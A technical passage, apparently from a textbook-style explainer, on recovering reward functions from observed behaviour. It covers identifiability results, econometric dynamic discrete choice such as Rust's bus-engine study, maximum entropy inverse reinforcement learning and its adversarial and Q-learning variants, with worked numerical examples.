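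Suppose people drove a robot past a tree on the left in 70 per cent of the recordings and on the right in the rest. A robot that imitates them perfectly will go left 70 per cent of the time, even if the left route is longer. If the left route has a reward of −3 and the right has a reward of −2, a maximum entropy robot at α = 1 will go left only 27 per cent of the time. An observer can calculate a reward from the imitator's log-probabilities that favours the left by 0.85α. But this reward is only another way of expressing how often people went left, and the imitator didn't use it to choose a route.

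Some methods combine the two approaches. Cheng and colleagues describe Flow Q-Learning, which first fits a flow policy to recorded behaviour, then trains a second, faster policy to choose actions with high Q-values while staying close to the first. The recorded behaviour acts much like a reference policy, although the penalty for deviating from it takes a different form.

An engineer can tell the approaches apart by changing the task. If they lower the reward for the left route, a path integral controller responds at its next step. Soft actor-critic needs more training with the new reward, and an imitator needs new demonstrations.

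## How much of a reward function can be recovered from behaviour?

An observer who only wants to reproduce an agent's behaviour in the same environment can copy its policy without knowing its reward function. The reward function becomes useful when the environment changes and the observer wants to predict what the agent will do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) takes this concern from the economist Robert Lucas, who objected in 1976 that people adjust their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so models fitted to their old decisions predict badly.

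Suppose for now that the observer knows the exact policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature α, and that the agent follows the soft Bellman equation.

### All the rewards that fit

Even then, many rewards explain the policy. As we saw earlier, any function v that assigns a number to each state gives one of them:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

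With this reward, v solves the soft Bellman equation, and Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s), whose softmax is π.

Cao and colleagues prove that no other rewards produce π. Any reward that produces π has some soft value function V, and the soft advantage identity, α log π = Q − V, implies that the reward has the form above with v = V. According to Kang, the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved essentially the same result for discrete choice models in 2002.

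The terms in v are potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, for agents that maximise reward alone, potential shaping never changes which policy is optimal. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

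An observer who knows the environment can infer much less about the rewards of an agent that always acts optimally than about those of a soft agent. If the agent always takes the same action, the observer can lower the rewards of the other actions by any amount and still explain its behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that even a constant reward fits, since every policy is then optimal. A soft agent sometimes takes worse actions, and the observer can infer how much worse they are from how often the agent takes them.

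### Two states, two rewards

The remaining ambiguity can lead to very different predictions. Suppose an agent in state A or B can either stay where it is or switch to the other state. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 1, and suppose the agent stays 80 per cent of the time in each state. The log-probabilities are −0.223 for staying and −1.609 for switching.

Setting v = 0 in both states gives what we can call the flat reward. Setting v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0 gives the tilted reward:

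| State and action | Next state | Flat reward | Tilted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | −0.223 | −0.223 + 1 − 0.9 = −0.123 |
| A, switch | B | −1.609 | −1.609 + 1 − 0 = −0.609 |
| B, stay | B | −0.223 | −0.223 + 0 − 0 = −0.223 |
| B, switch | A | −1.609 | −1.609 + 0 − 0.9 = −2.509 |

Under the tilted reward, staying in A has a Q value of −0.123 + 0.9 = 0.777 and switching has a Q value of −0.609. The difference is 1.386, the logarithm of 4, so the agent stays four times as often as it switches. The same is true in B.

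Now exchange the effects of the two actions in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "switch" leads back to A. The reward for each action remains the same. Under the flat reward, V = 0 still solves the soft Bellman equation, so the agent still chooses "stay" in A 80 per cent of the time. Under the tilted reward, the new values must satisfy

V(A) = log[exp(−0.123 + 0.9V(B)) + exp(−0.609 + 0.9V(A))]

V(B) = log[exp(−0.223 + 0.9V(B)) + exp(−2.509 + 0.9V(A))]

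Repeated updates converge to V(A) ≈ 0.19 and V(B) ≈ −0.50. In A, the Q value of "stay" is now −0.123 − 0.450 = −0.573, and that of "switch" is −0.609 + 0.170 = −0.439. The agent therefore chooses "stay" with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.134)), or about 47 per cent.

Under the tilted reward, much of the appeal of "stay" in A was that it kept the agent there. Under the flat reward, all of that appeal comes from the action itself, so the predicted behaviour does not change when the action starts to lead elsewhere.

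This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues, who showed that shaping is harmless in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The table instead gives each action a fixed reward, which includes the value of the state that action used to lead to. If we recalculated the shaping terms after the exchange, the tilted reward would also predict 80 per cent.

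Other changes would separate the two rewards as well:

| Situation | Flat: stay in A | Tilted: stay in A | Flat: stay in B | Tilted: stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Effects exchanged in A | 80% | 47% | 80% | 84% |
| γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 80% | 69% | 80% | 88% |
| Last decision before a known end | 80% | 62% | 80% | 91% |

### Watching a second agent

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the future. The observer can separate the two by watching another agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

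Suppose the tilted reward is the true one, and the observer also sees an agent with γ = 0.5, which stays 69.4 per cent of the time in A and 87.6 per cent in B. Write D for v(A) − v(B) for the original agent and d for the same difference for the new agent. Both agents must imply the same gap between the rewards for staying and switching in A:

1.386 − 0.9D = 0.819 − 0.5d

They must also imply the same gap between the rewards for staying in A and staying in B:

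0.1D = −0.233 + 0.5d

Adding the equations gives 1.386 − 0.8D = 0.586, so D = 1. The observer has recovered the tilted reward, up to a constant added to every entry.

In general, the observer solves a system of linear equations, with one equation for each action in each state and two unknown values per state. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so two agents are typically enough if the actions have varied effects. If actions don't affect the next state, observing a second agent with a different discount factor adds no information, because patient and impatient agents behave the same way. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if the two agents' shaping terms can be equal only when both potentials are constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions that are both necessary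 and sufficient.

The two problems also need to differ enough. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the figure −0.233 changes the estimate of D by 0.0125. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89, the same error would change the estimate by 0.89, nearly as large as D.

The observer must also know both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that if the observer assumes the wrong ones, the true reward may not be among the rewards that fit. This can happen even with one agent. If an observer assumes γ = 0.5 for the original agent, the tilted reward's gap between staying and switching in A requires D = 1.8, but its gap between staying in A and staying in B requires D = 0.2. The observer will therefore reject the true reward, although many false ones still fit. The paper proposes inferring the discount factors along with the reward.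 In its experiments, when there were enough different experts, only a small set of discount factors was consistent with any reward.

### Watching an agent with a deadline

One agent can be enough if the task ends at a known time and the reward function doesn't change over time. At the last decision there is no future to consider, so the choice probabilities show the differences between immediate rewards in each state. Earlier decisions then show how the states compare with one another.

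*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when a reward function can be recovered from behaviour in environments without randomness. If the agent always starts in the same state, the probabilities of whole trajectories determine their total rewards up to a constant. Dividing those totals among individual steps requires a sufficiently varied set of trajectories.

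Suppose a mouse runs through a maze of black and white squares, and every move takes it to a square of the other colour. All paths of a given length from the same start visit black squares at the same times. Raising the reward of every black square by the same amount therefore adds the same total to each of these paths and doesn't affect the mouse's behaviour. If the mouse can also stand still, different paths can spend different amounts of time on black squares, and this ambiguity in the reward disappears.

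If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, Kim and colleagues prove that, given a long enough horizon, its behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than one divides the length of every cycle. Being able to stand still is enough to meet this condition, because it creates a cycle of length one. They therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put.

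The method can fail when transitions between states are random. In their counterexample, the next state is chosen uniformly at random whatever the agent does, and one state is worth 10 more than the others. The agent can't make that state more likely, so it chooses each action with equal probability, just as it would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments in which each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. The observer must also know any reward given at the end, and needs many separate trajectories to learn how the policy changes as time runs out.

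### Rewards that ignore the action

The observer might instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. The formula for r must then give the same value for every action, which restricts v.

This assumption can be tested. In the two-state example, the agent's behaviour in A requires 0.9D = 1.386, but its behaviour in B requires 0.9D = −1.386, so no reward that does not depend on the action can explain this agent. If the agent instead switched 80 per cent of the time in B, both states would require D = 1.54, and the reward for being in A would exceed the reward for being in B by 1.54.

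Cao and colleagues prove that when a state-only reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant, provided that the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action are constants. In an environment without randomness, we can check this condition by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The condition holds if chains of links connect all the states.

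It fails for a worker who alternates between morning and evening shifts whatever she does. With γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward of every morning state and subtract 10 from that of every evening state without changing her choices. In a random environment, having all the states linked is not enough to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent with only one action, which can lead to any state, so that all the states are linked but the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward.

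If no state-only reward fits exactly, they suggest choosing v by least squares to make the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the agent that stays 80 per cent of the time in both states, this gives D = 0 and therefore the flat reward, which would be wrong if the tilted reward were the true one.

### Assuming one reward is known

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often at zero. Kang proves that this determines all the other rewards. The anchor's known reward gives an equation for V that involves only observed probabilities, and the other rewards can then be calculated from V.

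If we assume that staying earns 0 in both states of the example, then V = 0.9V + 0.223, so V = 2.23 in both. The reward for switching is −1.609 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 2.23 = −1.386. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because any behaviour can be explained by some reward that satisfies it. This is true in the original environment, but after the actions in A are exchanged, the anchored reward predicts "stay" 80 per cent of the time and the tilted reward predicts it 47 per cent of the time.

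This happens even though the tilted reward violates the assumption only slightly, by being 0.1 higher for staying in A than for staying in B. If an agent with γ = 0.9 could stay forever, the discounted sum of this difference would be 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the whole difference between v(A) and v(B). Someone who uses an anchor to predict behaviour in a new environment therefore needs good evidence about the anchor's reward in every state.

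### Temperature and the scale of rewards

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows α. In a single choice, the probabilities reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature. Dividing the soft Bellman equation by α shows that the same is true over many steps:

V(s)/α = log Σ exp[r(s, a)/α + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)/α]

Doubling both an agent's rewards and its temperature therefore leaves its behaviour unchanged in every environment, for every discount factor and deadline. None of the methods above can detect this change, so when the temperature α is unknown, they recover the reward only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

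If we double the flat reward but keep α = 1, the agent stays 94 per cent of the time instead of 80. Halving α instead has the same effect. An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent that stays more often cares more about the outcome or chooses less randomly.

Comparing agents also requires an assumption about their temperatures. Suppose two agents have the flat reward, but the one with γ = 0.5 has α = 2 and so stays only 67 per cent of the time in each state. If an observer assumes α = 1 for both, the behaviour in state A requires 0.9D − 0.5d to be 0.693, while the behaviour in state B requires it to be −0.693. No reward fits both agents, so the observer can tell that something is wrong, but a wrong assumption about temperature won't always produce a contradiction.

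The observer needs an outside measure to find the scale. For example, they could offer the agent an unexpected, one-off payment of £1 for switching. This raises the Q value of switching by £1 and reduces the log odds of staying by 1/α. If the odds fall from 4:1 to about 2.4:1, the log odds have fallen by 0.5 and α is £2. The calculation assumes that the agent's other rewards don't change and that the payment is small enough for its value to be proportional to the amount.

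### Which uses survive the ambiguity

A reward function can be useful even when the data leave it ambiguous. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward leave a given source of data the same and which leave the result of a given application the same. If every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same, the observer can safely use any reward that fits the data.

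For a soft-optimal policy observed in one environment, the comparison gives:

| Use of the reward | Unaffected by the choice of v? | Unaffected by the unknown scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the policy that earns the most reward in the same environment | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking two policies that start in the same state | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how much better one of them is | Yes | No |
| Deciding whether it is better to start in A or in B | No | Yes |
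| Predicting behaviour with new transitions or a new discount factor | No | Yes, if α stays the same |

The entries for v follow because shaping adds v(s) to the total discounted reward of every policy that starts in s. This term cancels when comparing two policies that start in the same state, but not when they start in different states. An engineer who wants a robot to outperform a demonstrator at a task in the same environment can therefore ignore the ambiguity, but it matters to an economist who wants to predict the effects of a new economic policy.

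Skalse and colleagues use the same framework to compare sources of data. One source is at least as informative as another if it rules out every reward that the other does. Combining sources can help because each may rule out rewards that the others allow.

### Errors from finite data

Observers must estimate the policy from a limited number of choices, and how they choose among the reward functions that fit it affects how much the errors grow. Suppose the observer sees the two-state agent make 1,000 choices in each state. They can estimate the log odds of staying in A with a standard error of about 0.08. If they use "stay" as an anchor, the standard error of the reward for switching in A is about 0.26, because solving for V divides any error in the anchor's log-probability by 1 − γ. The rewards of patient agents can therefore be especially hard to recover. If the agent behaved the same way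 with γ = 0.99, the standard error would be about 2.3, larger than the reward being estimated.

Denis Belomestny and colleagues analyse this kind of error more generally in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first estimates the policy, then uses least squares to select one reward from all those that fit. They bound the error in this reward in terms of the amount of data, the temperature and the complexity of the policies considered. The bounds account for the dependence of each observed state on the one before. If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, approximating them adds error.

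They also prove a lower bound on the error of any method, which applies even when v is fixed in advance, so settling the ambiguity doesn't remove the statistical problem. Belomestny and colleagues say that their least-squares step only selects one of the rewards that fit. Even with unlimited data, the method would therefore converge to that reward, which may not be the agent's actual one.

Their measure of error gives more weight to the states and actions that the expert visits often, so an estimate can do well on it and still be badly wrong about rare actions. If an action accounts for one observation in 1,000 and its estimated reward is wrong by 5, the mistake adds only 0.025 to the average squared error. The same mistake could matter much more in a new environment where the agent had reason to take that action often.

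## How is a reward function learned from recorded choices?

An observer who has only recorded choices usually proposes a reward function with a few adjustable numbers, then looks for the values that make those choices most probable. Economists fitted the softmax model to sequences of decisions this way about twenty years before machine learning researchers did.

### Replacing bus engines

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacement is expensive, but an old engine costs more to run and may break down with passengers on board. Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses, drawn from ten years of records that Zurcher supplied.

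The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine has an operating cost that rises with mileage, while replacing it has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, although if only these costs mattered, it would be best to replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew of factors missing from the records, such as a driver's report or a shortage of service bays, and represented them as Gumbel shocks to the two options. The choice probabilities are then the softmax of Q.

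Rust included the shocks in the decision problem. The usual alternative was to find the best rule without shocks and then add an error to it, which describes an agent who plans perfectly and then departs from the plan at random.

To fit the model, Rust used what he called a *nested fixed point* algorithm:

1. Guess the replacement cost and how fast operating costs rise with mileage.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess, which gives the probability of replacement at each mileage.
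3. Add up the log-probabilities of the decisions that Zurcher actually made.
4. Change the guess in a direction that raises this total, and return to step 2.

On an IBM PC, step 2 took about a minute and a complete evaluation of one guess took about four.

The estimates are in units of α, because choices determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. For the newer buses, the estimated cost of replacing an engine was 11.7α. Zurcher's figures put the actual cost at $9,499, so α was about $810, and Rust could convert the other estimates into dollars. Monthly operating costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, but by only $1.70 on an older group. The faster rise explained why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although they cost about 25 per cent more to replace.

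Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing a forward-looking model (γ = 0.9999) with a short-sighted one (γ = 0). The forward-looking model fitted significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004). For the older group at 450,000 miles, the extra operating cost in the short-sighted model is 6.44α and the replacement cost is 7.64α, so the monthly probability of replacement is 1/(1 + exp(1.20)), or 23 per cent. In the forward-looking model, this probability levels off at about 7 per cent at high mileages. When Rust asked Zurcher which fitted curves best described his behaviour, he chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent.

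The statistical test works only because Rust assumed a simple formula for operating costs. When he let the cost be any function of mileage, the two discount factors fit the data equally well, which is the ambiguity described in the previous section. He still rejected γ = 0 because it implied that operating costs rose implausibly fast.

The fitted reward lets an economist predict how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices. The records alone could not show this because prices had hardly changed during the ten years. At the actual parts cost of $4,343, the short-sighted and forward-looking models predict the same demand. The short-sighted model would predict more replacements than the forward-looking one if engines became cheaper, and fewer if they became more expensive.

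The model also assumes, less plausibly, that given the mileage, this month's shocks do not depend on last month's. But an engine that is faulty one month may well be faulty the next. Rust found strong evidence against this assumption for the newer buses, though not for the older group.

### Reading values off choice frequencies

Solving the decision problem again for every guess was so slow that researchers could use only very simple models. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed how to avoid this in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*. They proved that if the observer knows the distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the values of the options. With Gumbel shocks, each difference is α times the log odds.

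To get from differences to the value of a state, rearrange the soft advantage identity:

V(s) = Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

This is true for every action, so the observer can use any action whose Q is easy to compute. In Hotz and Miller's example, a couple decides in each period whether to undergo sterilisation. Sterilisation is permanent, so its value depends only on the children the couple already has, not on later decisions.

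Suppose α = 1 and sterilisation next year is worth 10 to a couple with two children and 9.5 to a couple with three. If 30 per cent of couples with two children choose it, the value of that state is 10 − log 0.3 = 11.20. If 60 per cent of couples with three children choose it, the value of that state is 9.5 − log 0.6 = 10.01. If a couple with two children waits this year and has a 20 per cent chance of a birth, the expected value of their future is 0.8 × 11.20 + 0.2 × 10.01 = 10.97 before discounting. Next year's choice frequencies reflect what couples expect from all later years, so the observer does not have to work backwards from the end of life.

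For each guess at the reward's parameters, the observer computes the difference in value between the two options, converts it into a predicted probability, and compares that probability with the recorded choices. Hotz and Miller applied the method to contraceptive choices in the 1975 National Fertility Survey. Their model had so many states that they considered the usual maximum likelihood approach computationally impractical.

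The shortcut relies on good estimates of the frequencies. If a survey contains only ten couples with five children, one more sterilisation among them could raise the estimated probability of sterilisation from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the estimated value of the state by 0.69. Many problems also have no permanent option. For these, *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) simulates future choices instead.

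Hotz and Miller also point out that the choice frequencies describe behaviour only under existing conditions. To predict behaviour under new conditions, the observer has to solve the decision problem, unless another group already behaves as the first group would after the change.

### Matching feature counts

Machine learning researchers wanted programs that could imitate skilled people. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed describing each state by *features*, such as the number of lanes on a road, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a learner's average feature counts match the expert's, it gets the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many policies can produce the same counts.

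Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Jaynes's principle to choose among them. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average counts, they take the one with the highest entropy. If actions have certain results, this gives

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the total of each feature along the path and θ lists the weights, in units of α. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths.

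The log-probability of an observed path is θ · f(path) − log Z. Raising a weight in θ slightly raises log Z in proportion to the model's expected count of the corresponding feature. The slope of the average log-probability with respect to that weight is therefore the feature's average observed count minus its expected count. The algorithm raises the weight if this difference is positive and lowers it if negative.

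Suppose drivers can take one of three routes:

| Route | Miles | Left turns | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 70% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 10% |

The drivers average 3.9 miles and 0.5 left turns. If both weights start at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third and expects 4 miles and 1 left turn. The drivers' averages are lower by 0.1 miles and 0.5 left turns, so the algorithm lowers both weights, and the left-turn weight by more. It stops when the model's expected values match the drivers' averages, at weights of about −0.88 per mile and −1.07 per left turn. These drivers therefore dislike a left turn about as much as 1.2 extra miles. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse solution.

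A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes:

1. Set Z to 1 in every state where a path can end.
2. Work backwards. The Z of an action is exp(reward) times the Z of the state it leads to, and the Z of a state is the sum over its actions.
3. Divide the Z of each action by the Z of its state to get the action's probability.
4. Work forwards from the starting state, using these probabilities to compute how often the agent should visit each state.
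5. Multiply the expected visits by the features of each state and add up the results.

The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation in exponential form, with log Z in place of V/α. In the two-step tree from an earlier section, it gives Z = 5.44 for Left and 4.48 for Right, and the forward pass assigns Left a probability of 54.8 per cent.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The researchers split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, which they described with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

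They compared the method with three others, all given the start and end of each trip. The simplest predicted the fastest route. *Maximum margin planning* searches for weights that make the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a margin. This can be a problem when drivers behave imperfectly, because there may be no weights that make their routes the best.

The third method applied a softmax to ordinary Q-values at each junction. Suppose three routes are equally good and two begin with the same turn. This method gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, because it splits the probability at the junction without counting the routes beyond it. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

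| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax at each junction, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

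All the improvements were statistically significant. The gain in matched distance over the best alternative is small, at about one percentage point. The gain in log-probability is more substantial. A difference of 1.06 means that the model typically gives the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the best alternative does. Log-probability is also the more relevant score for predicting how likely a driver is to use a particular street.

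### When outcomes are random

A road network is nearly deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. The 2008 paper handles random environments only approximately, by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Its backward pass averages Z over the possible next states. This is an average of exponentials, so it introduces the same error as conditioning on success, which led the robot to gamble.

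The mistake also distorts the learning of rewards. In the earlier example, the gamble gives a reward of +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, while the safe option gives 0. A softmax agent with α = 1 gambles 1.8 per cent of the time. Under the 2008 approximation, the odds of gambling are 0.1 exp(5θ) + 0.9 exp(−5θ), which are at least 0.6 for any weight θ. The predicted probability of gambling is therefore at least 37.5 per cent, so no weight can fit the choices of a more cautious agent such as this one.

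The Pittsburgh group began to extend the method to random dynamics in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009). *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Drew Bagnell and Anind Dey, 2010) provided the lasting solution, in which the observer maximises *causal entropy*. This adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. Conditioning each action on the whole sequence of states could let the agent's choice depend on random outcomes that had not happened yet.

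Maximising causal entropy subject to the same feature counts gives the soft Bellman policy. With α = 1, Oh, in *Robot Learning*, writes the backward pass as

log Z(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) log Z(s′)

The average now applies to log Z instead of Z. In the example, the log odds of gambling become −4θ, so the observer recovers the correct weight of 1. The learning rule is still observed minus expected feature counts.

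### Predicting where people will walk

A robot that shares a room with people needs to predict where they will walk. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), Ziebart, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues used recorded trajectories to learn the rewards for walking through different parts of a room, then predicted new trajectories with the fitted model.

The observer first predicts where the person is heading. For each possible destination, the observer runs the backward pass and subtracts the soft value of the person's starting point from that of their current position. By Bayes' rule, with α = 1, each destination's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of this difference. If someone's first steps raise the soft value for the coffee machine by 1 and lower the soft value for the exit by 1, the odds of the coffee machine over the exit rise by a factor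 of exp(2), about 7.4.

A forward pass from the current position then gives the probability that the person will cross each part of the floor, averaged over the destinations. The robot can add a penalty for being where people are likely to walk and plan its path around them. If someone moves a table, the observer updates the map but keeps the learned weights. A model that memorised the usual paths would still predict that people will walk through the spot where the table now stands.

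The taxi study used the same calculation to guess where a driver was going. In one example with five possible destinations, starting out westward made the three eastern ones very unlikely. Which of the other two was more likely then depended mainly on how often drivers had gone to each before.

### Sampling paths instead of listing states

Every method so far requires either few enough states to solve the problem exactly or enough data to estimate choice frequencies in each state. A robot arm's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so neither approach works directly. Dai and Du classify inverse reinforcement learning among energy-based models, which they say differ mostly in how they handle Z and sampling.

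*Guided Cost Learning* (Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z from sampled trajectories. If the robot draws each trajectory with probability q, the average of exp(total reward/α)/q approaches Z over many draws. The hard part is choosing q. In the two-step tree, where Z is 9.92, sampling the three paths equally often gives estimates of 8.15 or 13.45 from single draws, while sampling them with their softmax probabilities gives exactly 9.92 every time. In a large problem with a poorly chosen q, the samples can miss nearly all of the paths that contribute most to Z.

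Finn and colleagues therefore train the sampler along with the reward. The robot improves its policy a little under the current reward and collects new trajectories. The algorithm then raises the reward of the demonstrations relative to the weighted samples. The reward can be a neural network, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. In a test where a physical robot had to place a dish in a rack, the method succeeded every time, while an earlier method that did not adapt its samples always failed.

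### Adversarial training

We can also avoid estimating Z by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon reward the learner for actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. This can produce good imitation, but once the learner succeeds, the classifier can no longer distinguish the two and outputs one half for every action, which leaves no useful reward to apply elsewhere.

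Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine changed the classifier in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

exp(f/α) / [exp(f/α) + π(a|s)]

where π is the learner's current policy and f is the function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert and the classifier is right to be undecided, exp(f/α) must equal the expert's action probability. So f is α log π, the soft advantage, which includes the consequences of each action in the training environment and can therefore mislead a learner elsewhere, as we saw earlier.

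To separate the reward from those consequences, Fu and colleagues write f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is a reward that depends only on the state and h accounts for the potential shaping. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic and its states are sufficiently connected.

In one test, a reward that depended only on states was learned from a simulated four-legged robot. Two of the robot's legs were then disabled, so it needed a new gait. A policy trained on the learned reward scored about 130, compared with about 316 for one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, the score was about −41. Restricting the reward to states made it transferable, but the policy still performed well below one trained on the true reward.

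### Learning Q directly

Adversarial methods train a policy and a classifier against each other, which can be unstable. *IQ-Learn*, by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, trains only Q when there are few possible actions. The softmax of Q gives the policy, and the observer can then calculate the reward from the Bellman equation.

During training, IQ-Learn raises the implied reward Q(s, a) − γV(s′) on the expert's recorded steps and lowers V at the starting states. With only these two terms, the method would amount to ordinary imitation, because the discounted values of later states cancel along a recording and leave the total of Q − V, which is α times the log-probability of the expert's actions. Maximising this total would not take into account where the actions lead. The most common form of IQ-Learn therefore also penalises the square of the implied reward. This prevents the cancellation, so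 Q has to fit the expert's choices while keeping the implied rewards small over the whole recording.

In a simulated humanoid walking task with a single expert demonstration, IQ-Learn scored about 5,200, close to the expert's 5,300, while Ho and Ermon's method scored about 230. These scores measure how well each method imitates the expert, not how well it recovers the expert's reward. Many rewards could explain the same behaviour, and the penalty favours one whose squared values are small, which doesn't make it more likely to be the true one.

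### One model in two literatures

Economists and machine learning researchers developed these methods largely separately, but Kang proves that both groups were fitting the same model. If the private shocks in the economists' model are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale α, the agent has the same Q, policy and probability of producing any given recording as an agent that values entropy.

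The proof compares what the agents gain from randomness. When the economists' agent chooses option a, the shock to that option averages −α log π(a|s). This average is larger for poor options because the agent picks one only when its shock is unusually large. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1, the average shock is 0.41 when the agent picks A, 1.41 when it picks B and 2.41 when it picks C. Adding the reward gives 2.41 in each case. Averaged over all choices, the shock is 0.83, which equals the entropy bonus, so the two agents also agree on the value of every future state. If the shocks had a different average, every Q would shift by the same constant and the policy would stay the same.

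The equivalence also means that the models in the two literatures share their weaknesses. If real shocks persist from month to month, as Rust's test suggested for some of his buses, then an entropy-regularised agent who sees only the mileage describes Zurcher as poorly as Rust's model does.

Researchers have begun to combine the two sets of tools. In 2025, Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and colleagues published a method that trains a neural network to estimate Q so that the recorded choices are probable and the Bellman equation holds for the econometricians' anchor action, whose reward the observer knows. The method doesn't require estimating the transition probabilities or assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

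Training must also correct for the bias that random outcomes add to squared errors. In the earlier example of an action that leads to a state worth 0 or 2, even the correct values give a squared error of 1, which is the variance of the next state's value. The 2025 method trains another model to predict the average value of the next state, uses that prediction to estimate the variance, and subtracts the variance from the squared error. This reduces the error in the example to zero, so training no longer pushes the values away from the correct ones.

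In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny and colleagues use a recorded trajectory to compute the least-squares reward described in the previous section. Their method updates two sets of estimates at different speeds. The error bound has separate terms for the fitted policy, the functions used to approximate the unknown values, and the updates, so an observer can see which errors more data would reduce and which would need a richer set of functions.

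## Do people choose as the model says?

A softmax model of human choice predicts that people make an error less often the more reward it loses, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, and that someone who makes an error once is no more likely to repeat it in the next identical choice. Pitis proposes his axioms as rules for designing agents, so human behaviour can't refute them. But an observer who uses a softmax to infer what people want needs these predictions to be roughly true.

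### Games with noisy players

Games are a demanding test of the first prediction because how much a player loses by making an error depends on what the other players do. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed a solution called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player's choice probabilities are the softmax of their expected payoffs, given the other players' actual choice probabilities. As the temperature falls to zero, the players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

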